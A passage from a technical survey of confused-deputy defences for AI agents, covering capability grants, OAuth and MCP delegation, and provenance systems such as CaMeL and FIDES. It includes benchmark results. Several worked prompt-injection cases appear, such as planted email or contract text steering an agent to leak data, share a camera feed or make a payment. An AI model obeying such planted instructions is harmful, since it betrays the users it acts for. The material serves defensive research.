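Capability researchers have conceded part of this. Karp (2022) agreed that a flawed implementation can produce a confused deputy even with capabilities, but added that "you have to work really hard" to create one. In the mailing-list discussion *Confused deputy*, Karp (2026) defines the problem narrowly, as a deputy using its permissions on a resource that somebody else designated. The discussion doesn't mention the 2016 proof, but by that definition the copying program isn't a confused deputy, because its own code designated *b*.

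Miller concedes more in his contribution to the discussion. He argues that a deputy is safe if it relies only on capabilities to designate resources, but that many normal deputies don't, even in a capability system. He expects most of them to be safe anyway, though this argument can't prove it.

The narrow definition fits the compiler well. It is less useful for an assistant that reads mail, because the attacker usually gets in by influencing a choice that the deputy makes with capabilities it already has. William Leslie, another participant, describes an easy way to build a confused deputy out of capabilities, which is to have the deputy put them all in a table and let the client choose one. An AI agent with a list of tools is close to that description if text from strangers can affect which tool it picks.

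### Permissions that can only shrink

Designs for agents therefore try to keep the table small for each task. Many draw on *macaroons*, a kind of web credential from 2014 whose holder can add restrictions but not remove them. The service that issues one computes a code *s*₀ from a secret key *k* and an identifier. Each added restriction *c* produces a new code from the previous one:

*s*₀ = HMAC(*k*, identifier)

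*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, *c*₁)

*s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, *c*₂)

HMAC is a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Someone who receives *s*₁ can add the restriction *c*₂ and pass on *s*₂, but the next holder cannot recover *s*₁ to remove *c*₂. The service has *k*, so it can recompute the sequence to check it. The owner's assistant could take a macaroon for the camera feed, add "only to her sister" and "only until noon", and give the result to another program without contacting the issuer.

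Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, adapt this principle to agents that pass work to other agents. In their main example, a user asks for a summary of a confidential contract, and the first agent passes the formatting to a second. A clause planted in the contract tells whoever reads it to send certain terms to an outside web address. DelegateGuard gives each agent a capability tied to a grant with seven parts:

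*G* = ⟨*h*, *p*, *L*, *O*, *S*, *d*, *r*⟩

Here *h* is the agent that holds the grant and *p* is the purpose. *L* is the set of data labels the agent may handle, such as "confidential contract". *O* is the set of permitted operations and *S* is the set of permitted destinations. The number *d* limits how many more times agents may pass the grant on, and *r* records whether someone has revoked the grant.

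Before any data moves, a monitor outside the language model checks that the agent holds the capability and that the purpose, labels, operation and destination all fall within its grant. An agent may create a smaller grant *G*′ for another agent only if *p*′ falls within *p* and

*L*′ ⊆ *L*, *O*′ ⊆ *O*, *S*′ ⊆ *S*, *d*′ < *d*

The formatting agent may send only to the user, so the monitor blocks anything it tries to send to the outside address. If the user cancels the task, the monitor revokes the first agent's capability and every capability derived from it.

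Tran-Truong and colleagues show that every transfer the monitor carries out traces back to a grant the user authorised, through a chain of active grants, each smaller than the one before. They argue by induction that the first grant comes from a trusted source, each later one passes the test above, and no data moves until the monitor has checked the chain. The argument assumes that all data movement goes through the monitor.

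They also prove that a monitor cannot block every leak if it decides without inspecting message contents and permits a destination that outsiders can see. Because it permits a harmless message to that destination, it must also permit one full of secrets with the same declared details.

### What the tests found

DelegateGuard blocked all 45 attacks in a test set covering five office tasks, without blocking any of the matching legitimate actions. Tran-Truong and colleagues acknowledge that this mostly confirms that the software follows its rules, since each attack openly breaks one. Two small language models, with 7 and 3 billion parameters, attempted the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of the 45 cases, which left the monitor to stop nearly all of the attacks.

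In a longer test, a model could converse over several turns and try again after a refusal. Secrets leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without protection and in 9 with it. All nine leaks with protection were in a code-review task whose permitted destination was a public comment.

The most informative test used 26 attacks, most of which stayed within the granted authority. DelegateGuard and a plain list of allowed destinations each leaked in three. DelegateGuard's advantage was that it blocked ten other cases that the plain list allowed. In five of these, the agent acted after the user had cancelled the task, and in the other five it sent the wrong data to a permitted destination. A filter that looked for the secret in outgoing messages stopped every leak but also blocked four of five legitimate actions.

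The limits on destinations and data probably account for most of the effect in these results. The purpose in a "purpose-bound" capability probably contributes little, because the untrusted agent states the purpose of each action, and a compromised agent can state a permitted one.

The same difficulty arises in *AgentCap* (Suresh and Gao, 2026), which issues a signed, short-lived token for each approved tool call. Each token is tied to one action, resource and stated intent, but the model supplies the intent. Suresh and Gao recognise that these tokens aren't enough when an attacker chooses the details of a call. For example, an agent might read a planted transaction record and send a payment to the attacker under the valid intent of paying a bill. AgentCap therefore also rejects recipients who appear only in untrusted content.

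On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted instructions, AgentCap reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 33% to zero on GPT-5.4 and from 46% to 5% on GPT-4o. When nobody was attacking, it lowered the share of tasks completed by 7 percentage points on GPT-5.4 and 3 on GPT-4o. These tests compare the whole system with an unprotected agent and one other defence, so they don't measure how much the tokens contribute without the check on the recipient.

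*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) applies capabilities to agents that write programs. It uses a feature of the Scala 3 programming language that tracks which capabilities a piece of code holds, and therefore which side effects it can have.

### Who chooses the capability

In Hardy's design, the user chose a file by handing over a capability to it. An agent's user usually writes a sentence instead, which something has to turn into capabilities. If the model does this after reading a stranger's text, the stranger can influence the choice. Mellafe Zuvic calls it circular for a model to set the limits of its own calls, because an instruction that corrupts the call could also corrupt the limits. He excludes model output from every stage of writing the policy. This also guards against models that someone has tampered with before use, which he considers too, and which could propose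 bad limits from the start. For planted text alone, the rule seems stricter than necessary, since a model could propose limits before it opened any outside text.

DelegateGuard leaves the choice to a *trusted adapter*, a component that turns the user's task into the first grant. The prototype uses ready-made templates for this. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one unnecessary outside destination to the grant, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded, although the monitor worked as before. Several other mistakes, such as leaving out a necessary operation, blocked legitimate work instead.

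Even a good grant may leave the model some choice. In DelegateGuard, a grant can authorize several destinations and leave the agent to designate one, which separates designation from authority again. Karp argued similarly in 2022 that a credential that covers very little, "say to a single resource", is a capability, whereas a broad one lets the deputy choose a different resource from the one the user meant.

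For the household, an adapter could turn "summarise the night's mail" into permission to read the mail and reply to the owner. The stranger's email names the camera and an outside address but gives the assistant no authority over either. The model may well try to share the feed, but the attempt would fail because it lacks the capability. The lodger's request for the feed also fails if the assistant uses only the capabilities that came with his request.

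The request "Deal with my mail" is harder to handle, because the owner may want her sister to see who is at the door. If the adapter supplies a general capability to share the feed, the stranger's email can get the assistant to send the feed to the outside address. A capability that only allows sharing the door camera's feed with the sister's address prevents this. The stranger could still prompt the assistant to share the feed with her sister at the wrong moment, which resembles the flag in the formal example, but the stranger would not receive the pictures. Replies to mail remain a problem, because if the assistant may answer people who write to it, the stranger can ask for details from other messages, and a check of capabilities alone would allow the reply.

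The hub could accept a capability for the feed from the phone, the assistant or a cloud service without relying on any of them to have checked the request. It would still need an up-to-date record of revoked capabilities, which both DelegateGuard and AgentCap keep at a central checkpoint. The camera would also have to refuse every command without a capability. If the manufacturer's app could still open the feed with an ordinary password, an assistant that knew the password could open it without using the hub.

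## Recording for whom an agent acts

A hub that accepts capabilities can act on a request without identifying the sender, but most online services identify the caller first and then look up what that caller may do. The engineers and standards bodies behind these identity systems think the confused deputy problem arises when the service a deputy calls cannot determine whose request the deputy is carrying. Their remedy is to include that information in the request. NCC Group's *Demystifying AWS’ AssumeRole and sts:ExternalId* (2019) describes this for cloud computing, where a program that takes on one customer's permissions needs a way to prove that it is acting for that customer.

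### One contractor with many customers

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing and storage. Its guidance imagines a customer who hires a contractor, Example Corp, to monitor spending. The customer creates a *role*, a set of permissions that somebody else can temporarily take on, and sets it to trust Example Corp's account. AWS's *The confused deputy problem* explains how this can go wrong:

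1. The customer gives Example Corp the name of the role, which isn't a secret.
2. Example Corp uses the name to take on the role and read the customer's account.
3. Another customer of Example Corp learns or guesses the name, and gives it to Example Corp as if the role were theirs.
4. Example Corp takes on the role again and reads the first customer's account on the other customer's behalf.

AWS confirms that the request in step 4 comes from Example Corp, which the role trusts. The operating system at Tymshare made the same kind of check when it confirmed that the compiler had its licence.

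The repair is an *external ID*, an extra value that Example Corp sends whenever it takes on a role:

1. Example Corp assigns each customer a unique identifier, such as 12345 for the first customer and 67890 for the other.
2. The first customer adds a condition to the role, so that AWS lets Example Corp take it on only with the value 12345.
3. Example Corp always sends the identifier of the customer whose request it is handling.
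4. If the other customer supplies the first customer's role name, Example Corp sends 67890 and AWS refuses.

The attacker can still choose the role but cannot choose the identifier, which comes from Example Corp's own records. AWS therefore doesn't treat the identifier as a secret, but insists that the contractor, not the customers, generate it. The security company Praetorian warns about contractors' websites that let any user create or change the identifier, which makes the attack possible again.

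The protection also depends on the customer adding the condition to the role, because a role without it accepts any identifier. AWS therefore advises contractors to try using each new role without the correct identifier, and to reject the role if the attempt succeeds.

AWS's own services can be confused in the same way. One of them, CloudTrail, writes activity logs to customers' storage. If a customer's storage accepts any log from CloudTrail, a stranger who knows the storage's name can have CloudTrail write the stranger's logs there. Requests from AWS services therefore identify the account the service is acting for, and the customer can refuse requests made for any account but their own.

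### When a service remembers the wrong consent

Many AI agents connect to tools through a common standard, the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP). The agent's side of the connection is an MCP client, and an MCP server offers the tools. MCP handles permissions with OAuth, a family of standards that let a user give an application access to an account without handing over the password. The user consents on a page run by the service's authorization server. That server sends the user's browser back to the application with a short-lived code, which the application exchanges for an *access token*. The application presents this token with its later requests.

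Some MCP servers are proxies that pass requests on to an outside service. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes an attack on proxies that have one fixed identity at the outside service, whichever client they are working for. If the outside service stores a user's files, the attack goes like this:

1. The user connects a legitimate client to her files through the proxy. The file service asks for her consent and leaves a cookie in her browser to record that she has approved the proxy.
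2. An attacker registers a new client with the proxy, which allows clients to register automatically. As the place to send codes, the attacker gives an address under the attacker's control.
3. The attacker sends the user a link that starts a connection for the new client.
4. She clicks the link. The file service recognises the proxy's identity and her cookie, so it skips the consent screen.
5. The proxy's code goes to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges it for a token and can reach her files through the proxy.

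The proxy is the confused deputy here. The user consented to the proxy, but the file service cannot detect that the proxy is now acting for a different client.

To fix this, the proxy must obtain the user's consent itself. Before it contacts the outside service, it must check a list of the clients this user has approved. If the client isn't on the list, the proxy must show her a page with the client's name, the permissions it wants and the address that will receive the code. A cookie that records her answer must apply only to that client.

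Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), part of the specification's 28 July 2026 revision, requires consent for each automatically registered client. The revision deprecates automatic registration, keeping it only for compatibility with older systems. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) recommends instead that a client identify itself by the web address of a public document, which lists the client's name and the addresses that may receive its codes. The authorization server fetches the document and checks the request against it. This check alone doesn't stop one program on a user's computer from posing as another.

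The revision also requires an MCP server to reject any token that was not issued for it, and forbids the server to pass a client's token on to another service. If it did, that service might wrongly treat the token as already checked by the server.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) leaves the whole authorization scheme optional, although Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, describes the revision as turning lessons from confused deputy failures into "non-negotiable requirements". *Delegation Without Trust* cites a study by Zhou and colleagues, which found that, before the revision, over 40% of 7,973 live MCP servers offered tools with no authentication. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in every one.

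### Naming both the user and the agent

A service that receives a request from an agent may need to know which agent is calling and which user it is working for. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a 2020 standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines a way to put both identities in one token.

They distinguish *impersonation* from *delegation*. An agent that impersonates a user receives a token that identifies only the user, so the service cannot tell them apart. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and the token names both. To obtain such a token, the agent sends the authorization server one token that represents the user and another that represents itself. The household assistant might receive a token with these contents:

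- **Subject:** the owner
- **Actor:** the assistant
- **Audience:** the hub, where the assistant will use the token
- **Scope:** share camera feeds
- **Expiry:** one minute from now

With both names, the hub can apply the rule that an agent *A* may do for a user *U* only what both of them may do:

Allowed = Priv(*U*) ∩ Priv(*A*)

The standard makes this rule possible but leaves the choice of policy to whoever runs the service. Surapani and colleagues point out that a user may request something the agent's operator prohibits, and that an operator may give an agent tools that a particular user has no right to use. The token therefore needs to identify both the user and the agent. If it identifies only the agent, the lodger can benefit from the assistant's access to the camera. If it identifies only the user, the hub cannot enforce a limit that applies to the assistant but not to the owner.

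IPC Inspection used the same intersection of permissions on phones, where the operating system could identify both apps. A token can carry the two names to a service on another network.

But scopes are often too broad for agents. As Surapani and colleagues note, an OAuth scope such as "files.read" doesn't specify which documents the agent needs, who may receive them or when the task ends. An OAuth extension called *rich authorization requests* adds structured details about a particular transaction, so an agent could request permission for one action on one resource, such as sharing the door camera's feed with the sister's address. Such a request is close to a narrow capability and has the same difficulty, since somebody has to translate the user's sentence into those details.

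### How a read-only task becomes a payment

Agents increasingly pass work to other agents, and each handover is a chance to lose information about what the user allowed. Surapani and colleagues illustrate this with an *orchestrator*, an agent that divides a task among sub-agents:

1. A user authorizes the orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox.
2. The orchestrator reads a message that contains text from an untrusted source.
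3. The text asks for something else, such as a payment.
4. The orchestrator passes this on to a finance sub-agent, but doesn't pass on the limit that the task is read-only.
5. The payment tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment.
6. The payment service has confirmed who is calling, but cannot tell that the request came from a message in the inbox and went beyond what the user delegated.

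The read-only limit is lost at step 4. The planted text has already misled the orchestrator by then, but writing a summary doesn't require the power to make payments. The finance agent has that power, and it receives the request without the read-only limit, the one fact that would have ruled out the payment.

A token that names both the user and the finance agent wouldn't necessarily help, because both of them may make payments. The payment would fail only if the orchestrator's limit also counted:

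Priv(user) ∩ Priv(orchestrator) ∩ Priv(finance agent)

If the orchestrator may only read, this set includes no payments. But a service can't calculate the set from the chain of agents, because the token exchange standard requires it to base its decision only on the token's main contents and the current agent, even if the token lists earlier agents as a history. The limit therefore has to be in the new token's scope. The standard allows an authorization server to issue a narrower token at each handover, but doesn't require it to.

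Even a narrower token helps only if the finance agent uses it. If the agent also has a standing credential for payments and uses that instead, the token's limits don't apply.

Two draft proposals from 2026 try to standardise the record of who passed a task to whom. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, observes that existing standards provide parts of this record but no consistent way to represent it. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, propose six formats. In the three stronger ones, each agent signs its own step, so auditors can later verify that it took part. The formats differ in how many earlier agents they reveal, so a service that bases its decision on the chain of agents needs a format that reveals enough of that chain.

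Such records seem to be rare. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems.

### Testing a broker between agents and tools

*Delegation Without Trust* examines how popular agent software deals with handovers and tests a stricter design. Panduranga Dantuluri and Jyotirmoy Sundi, who wrote the paper, work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. They assume that an attacker fully controls the model's output, and judge a system by whether the agent can still exceed its delegated authority.

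They consider four attacks: misusing an agent's legitimate authority, stealing a credential, using planted text to gain extra permissions, and taking over a sub-agent. They derive eight requirements from these attacks and check whether four widely used systems meet them. They run LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a language model, inspect the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the MCP specification.

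LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the requirements by default. They leave authorization to the developer and don't claim to provide it. MCP did somewhat better:

| Requirement | MCP's coverage |
|---|---|
| Every handover traces back to a person's grant | partial |
| A handover can only narrow authority | none |
| A stolen credential is useless to anyone else | partial |
| Credentials expire quickly | full |
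| Keys change automatically | partial or none |
| Revocation takes effect promptly | partial or none |
| A tamper-evident log covers every privileged action | partial or none |
| Software outside the model makes the decision | partial |

The three uncertain entries reflect a disagreement within the paper, which rates MCP differently in two places.

The stricter design is a *broker*, a program of about 160 lines that sits between agents and tools. At each handover, it issues a new short-lived token that covers only the sub-task and works only for the agent that receives it. The broker checks every tool call against the token without using the model, and it logs the chain of agents.

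It blocked all four attacks, each of which succeeded against an ordinary setup where every agent shared one broad credential and the model decided what to do. It also withstood 11 attacks on its own design and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 random scenarios, a sub-agent under an attacker's control could perform 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 in the ordinary setup. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, which is negligible compared with a model's response time.

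Most of these results follow from how the researchers built the two systems. The ordinary setup had no check outside the model, so it was bound to fail, and the figure of 1.5 actions reflects the small sub-tasks in the scenarios. The results still show that narrow delegation adds little overhead and that the program enforces it correctly. The researchers didn't use a live model, so they did not test whether agents could still do useful work under such limits.

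The broker refuses only what a token doesn't cover, so it can have stopped the confused deputy attack only if the token left out the harmful action. Dantuluri and Sundi describe no test in which the attacker stays within the delegated task. The broker also relies on agents' identities being genuine. In one test, an attacker who could present the victim's identity was able to use a stolen token.

### Whether anyone asked for the action

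The main objection to the identity engineers' approach is that identity shows who is calling, but not whether anyone asked for the action. Prasad and colleagues accept this about their own proposal, warning that a valid chain of agents doesn't make the content of a request safe and that intended-recipient checks won't remove every confused deputy. Surapani and colleagues find the same gap in the agent services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These services can limit which tools an agent reaches, but an agent's credential doesn't record which of the user's tasks justifies a call.

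The external ID avoids this difficulty because Example Corp's software is ordinary code that handles each request for a known customer, so it can attach the right identifier. An agent's model doesn't keep the owner's instruction apart from a stranger's email. Because the owner started the task, the software around the model attaches her name to the resulting tool call whether her instruction or the email led to it.

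One reply is that existing methods can solve much of the problem if developers apply them strictly. Tabata (2026) argues in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that agents don't need a fundamentally new model of identity and access, and that granting permissions step by step is especially important in long tasks. If every token covered a single action that the user had just approved, an agent would rarely have permission to do something the user hadn't asked for.

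But the user would then have to approve many actions. Surapani and colleagues suggest asking only about the riskiest ones, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. They want each question to show the exact action, its details and the sources that influenced it. They also warn that too many questions lead people to approve mechanically or to grant broad approvals that the system remembers. The attacker in the MCP proxy case exploited a remembered approval.

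Dantuluri and Sundi reply differently, treating identity as something other checks depend on. If software correctly decides that the owner may share the feed, but the credential is forged or too broad, the software has authorized the wrong party. They also consider limiting the damage worthwhile in itself, since a misled agent with a narrow token can do much less harm.

These replies justify the work on identity, but the first answers the objection only where the user sees enough to judge the particular action, and the second is largely a concession.

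### A neighbour, a lodger and a stranger

In the household, the approach works well against people who make requests under their own names. Suppose the company behind the assistant reaches many homes' hubs through one company account. A neighbour who uses the same assistant could register the owner's hub as his own and ask to see her door camera. An external ID prevents this because the company would send the neighbour's identifier, and the owner's hub accepts only hers.

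The lodger's request fails too, because its token names him as the user. It still fails even if the assistant passes it to a separate camera agent, as long as the new token names him and the camera agent uses it.

A request prompted by the stranger's email, however, carries a token that correctly names the owner and her assistant, both of whom are allowed to share the feed. If the token's scope covers sharing, the hub opens the stream.

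If the token covers only mail, the hub refuses. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a client that acts for a user should then request the missing permission. The owner might see a request for camera access that doesn't mention the email that prompted it. If she approved sharing for her sister last week, she might see no request at all, because under the specification clients should keep earlier permissions when they add new ones.

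A rich authorization request that named only the address of the owner's sister would stop the stranger from receiving the pictures, just as the equivalent capability did. With a broader permission, the hub's log would show that the owner's assistant shared the feed on her behalf. The log would not list the stranger as a caller, because the stranger only wrote a message that the assistant read.

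## Tracking where instructions and data came from

The hub's log leaves out the stranger because it records who made a request but not what led to it. *Provenance* is a record of the sources that influenced a value or an action. Researchers at Google, Microsoft and several universities want agents to keep this record for everything they read and to check it before each tool call. They think an agent may use a stranger's text in an answer but must not let it determine a side effect, such as a payment or a shared video feed.

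The rule applies to each part of an action separately. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an email whose text may come from a web page but whose recipient may not. In *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) describes a programming agent that reads the log of a failed test. The agent may use the log to identify the file that failed, but text in the log should not be able to mark a change as approved. Santos-Grueiro uses the term *authority laundering* for failures in which evidence gains the power to authorize something.

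### How labels spread

The simplest scheme has two *integrity labels*, trusted (T) and untrusted (U). When software computes a new value from old ones, the new value gets the least trusted label among them. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, write this with the symbol ⊔, for "combined with":

T ⊔ T = T

T ⊔ U = U

A summary of ten messages is labeled untrusted if a stranger wrote one of them. A second kind of label lists who may read a piece of data. If the owner and her sister may read one message, and the owner and the lodger may read another, only the owner may read a summary of both.

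A label also has to carry over from a decision to the steps that depend on it, as the attacker's flag does in the 2016 proof about capabilities. *SPA* (2026) gives every step inside a branch or loop the label of the condition that controls it.

A language model makes labelling harder because it mixes everything it reads, and software outside it cannot easily tell which input affected which part of the output. The safe assumption is that every input affected all of the output. Under that assumption, once an ordinary agent has read one stranger's email, everything it proposes is untrusted, including what the owner asked for. Costa and colleagues found that an agent running GPT-4o completed 93% of a set of messaging tasks with no restrictions, and 20% when software enforced policies based on these labels.

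Some exception is necessary, and the usual one is *endorsement*, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) defines as treating selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose. For example, the owner might read an email and confirm that her assistant may act on it. Each endorsement also creates a possible opening for an attacker to get malicious data treated as trusted.

### CaMeL and the night's mail

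CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, avoids most of this by planning before it reads outside text. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that CaMeL repairs a flaw in the Dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. In that pattern, a privileged model can call tools but never receives outside text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. The quarantined model's answers are stored in variables, which the privileged model can refer to by name without receiving their contents.

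This protects the choice of actions but not the values used in them. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. Someone who can edit the notes can get the quarantined model to return a different address, and the agent will send the document there.

CaMeL adds labels and a check. If the household's owner asks for a summary of the night's mail, it works like this:

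1. The privileged model sees her request and a description of the tools, but no mail. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python:

```
mail = read_mail(since="last night")
summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarise these messages", mail)
show_to_owner(summary)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the mail and attaches tags that record where the mail came from and who may read it.
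3. The quarantined model reads the mail, including the stranger's message, and returns a summary. The interpreter gives the summary the same tags as the mail.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that looks at the tool, the values and their tags, and allows or refuses the call.

The stranger's request for the camera feed gets as far as step 3. The quarantined model may well follow it, but that model can only produce text, and no line of the program shares the feed. The hub never receives a command to share it, so neither the hub nor the policy has to block one.

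The policy matters when the owner's own request involves the camera. Suppose she says "share the door camera with whoever asked for it last night", thinking of her sister:

```
mail = read_mail(since="last night")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Who asked for the door camera?", mail)
share_feed(camera="front door", recipient=address)
```

If the quarantined model returns the stranger's address, the interpreter records that it came from the email, and a policy that requires a trusted recipient blocks the call at the last line. CaMeL can then ask the owner to approve the call. But the policy would also block her sister's address if it came from an email, unless the policy accepts anyone in her contact list.

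*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) moves some of these checks earlier. It examines every path through a program before the program runs, so it could reject the second program before the assistant opened any mail. After rejecting a program, it gives the privileged model an example of what could go wrong so the model can repair the plan.

None of this helps against the lodger, because CaMeL trusts whoever is using it. His requests must still carry the user's identity or a narrow capability.

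### What CaMeL blocks and what it costs

Most of the tests use AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks on which Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap. It has 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill. Each attack run pairs one of them with an attacker's goal, planted as an instruction in an email, file or web page that the agent will read. Code then checks whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted.

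In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on the bank's 16 tasks and 9 attacks, three times each, with and without CaMeL's policies. The attack figures cover only the runs that finished.

| Setup | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no policies | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2, policies | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5, no policies | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
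| MiMo-v2.5, policies | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

Separating the two models stopped nearly all the attacks. The policies stopped the remaining few, but they also cut the number of completed tasks almost in half. Separation worked this well partly because of which attacks were chosen. In 97 of the 144 pairings, the attacker needed an action that no sensible program for the user's task would contain, so planning first was generally enough to stop the attack.

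Two of the five successful attacks came from a task that told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model, which had never seen the file, wrote a program that had a branch for each tool and used the file's contents to select one. Whoever wrote the file could therefore choose the agent's action.

### FIDES lets the planner look

Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, uses the same split between two models, but its planner chooses one tool call at a time instead of writing a whole program. Software hides a result from the planner only if reading it would make the planner's context less trusted. If the planner needs hidden text, it can open it, but its further proposals then count as untrusted. It can also have the quarantined model answer a question about the text in a restricted form, such as yes or no. A policy may endorse a yes-or-no answer because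 a single bit is too small to contain instructions.

A user might want a calendar entry created if any of three emails contains a meeting request. The planner first gets a yes-or-no answer on whether one does. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into a variable, and the planner passes the variable to the calendar without seeing its contents. An attacker could add a bogus meeting to the calendar this way but could not trigger a payment.

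With GPT-4o and no attacks, the percentage of AgentDojo tasks completed was:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policies | 75 | 70 | 99 | 93 |
| Ordinary, with policies | 37 | 73 | 38 | 20 |
| FIDES, with policies | 59 | 41 | 53 | 48 |

The policies make an ordinary agent complete fewer tasks, and FIDES recovers a good part of that loss, except on travel. On travel tasks, the policies didn't reduce what an ordinary agent completed, and GPT-4o handled the variables badly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

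Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks against the ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without policies and none against FIDES with policies, after removing cases that the benchmark misjudged. But they labelled data as untrusted wherever AgentDojo plants an attack, so the result shows that the policies work when the labels are right, not how often people would label real data correctly. They formally guarantee that secrets do not flow directly to places where they are forbidden, but the guarantee doesn't cover what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of tools.

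### Is the loss of usefulness overstated?

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues against the usual comparison between a protected agent that gets no human help and an unprotected one that acts without approval. The paper considers this unfair because many real products ask the user to approve each consequential action. It therefore counts the AgentDojo tasks that agents finished without asking for any approval. With o3-mini, an ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action finished 24% of the tasks this way, and FIDES finished 50%.

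Their own agent, PRUDENTIA, reached 59%. It builds on FIDES but gives the planner information about the labels and policies, so that the planner can avoid steps that would need approval. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of a series of actions. If an email contains a ten-item to-do list, the user endorses the email once rather than approving ten calls.

This answers the complaint about lost tasks well, but it relies more on the user, who has to notice a planted eleventh item before endorsing the list. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people would catch such items, and they leave the design of the question to later work.

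### Checking the action at the last moment

Santos-Grueiro's system, Context-to-Execution Integrity or CXI, lets a model propose any action and puts the check immediately before the side effect. A gate outside the model demands authority for three things:

1. Each protected field, such as a recipient, a file path or a record of approval.
2. The exact effect of any content that another system will carry out, such as a change to a program or a database command.
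3. The decision to act at all, including the decision to try again. This permission works only once.

All three have to refer to the same action. The gate computes a digest, a kind of fingerprint, of the whole action, so permission for one version doesn't carry over to an altered one. For protected fields the rule is:

*W* ↛ *X* unless *W* → *D* → *X*

*W* is text that an attacker could have written, and *X* is a protected field. *D* is a *typed release*, a narrow value that trusted code has validated for that one field. For example, a path found in a test log can fill the path field if the code accepts it as a valid path in the project, but it cannot fill the approval field.

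In the household example, a typed release could let an address from an email fill the recipient field only if the address belongs to the owner's sister. Even with the narrow capability, the stranger could still have made the assistant share the feed with the owner's sister at the wrong moment. The third requirement addresses this, because under CXI an email cannot trigger the sharing unless a policy also allows it to.

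Santos-Grueiro tested CXI on 400 programming tasks, of which the agent completed 231 safely. In 73 of the others the software could not parse the model's output, in 61 the effect had no authorization, and in 35 the agent acted but didn't achieve the task. Another 720 runs on AgentDojo produced 199 safe completions, but the runs mix six setups, so this is not a completion rate for CXI. No action in either test got past the gate without the required authority. Models often chose unauthorized actions, at least in tests that also offered an authorized one. In one such test, open models did so 196 times out of 300.

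An "escape" in these tests means an action without the authority that the policy requires, so actions that an overly permissive policy allows do not count as escapes. The guarantee covers only actions that go through the gate, and it assumes that the validating code is correct and the record of influences is complete. Outsiders cannot observe the internal state of a model that a company hosts, so for these models CXI relies on controlling what input the model receives when it fills in each protected field.

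### Gaps in the tracking

The record of influences can easily be incomplete. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter treated untrusted text as trusted once a program inserted it into a longer string. It could also miss the influence of a branch that the program did not take. An attacker can't simply get the privileged model to write a program that exploits these gaps, since that model never sees the attacker's text, but it might write one by accident.

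Their alternative is LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value has a label. Their computer-checked proof shows that changing a secret input cannot change the probabilities of what an outsider observes, except by affecting whether the program finishes. The proof covers every program in the language, including agents that write and run their own code.

Randori, an agent written in LLMbda, completed 36 of 48 banking runs on GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL with policies. Randori implements only some of CaMeL's policies, which probably explains part of the difference. Its planner may also write endorsements into the program before reading any outside data. On Qwen3.7-plus, Randori completed 36 runs with endorsements and 30 without. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded.

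### When one agent instructs another

Labels can also disappear between agents that are each well protected. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three CaMeL agents and ran them without policies: an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent. A user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack, but the database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The orchestrator never read the instruction, but its program pasted the summary into a message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request and sent the email.

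The repair, multi-CaMeL, gives agents one channel for instructions and another for data with its tags. The interpreter keeps anything that depends on a tool's output out of the instruction channel. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of runs without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. These are averages over five models, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro account for most of the 12.9%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so the benchmark can't measure what the design adds for that model.

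The loss in task completion seems to shrink as models improve. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, applying CaMeL to each agent lowered completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models.

### When the next step depends on the mail

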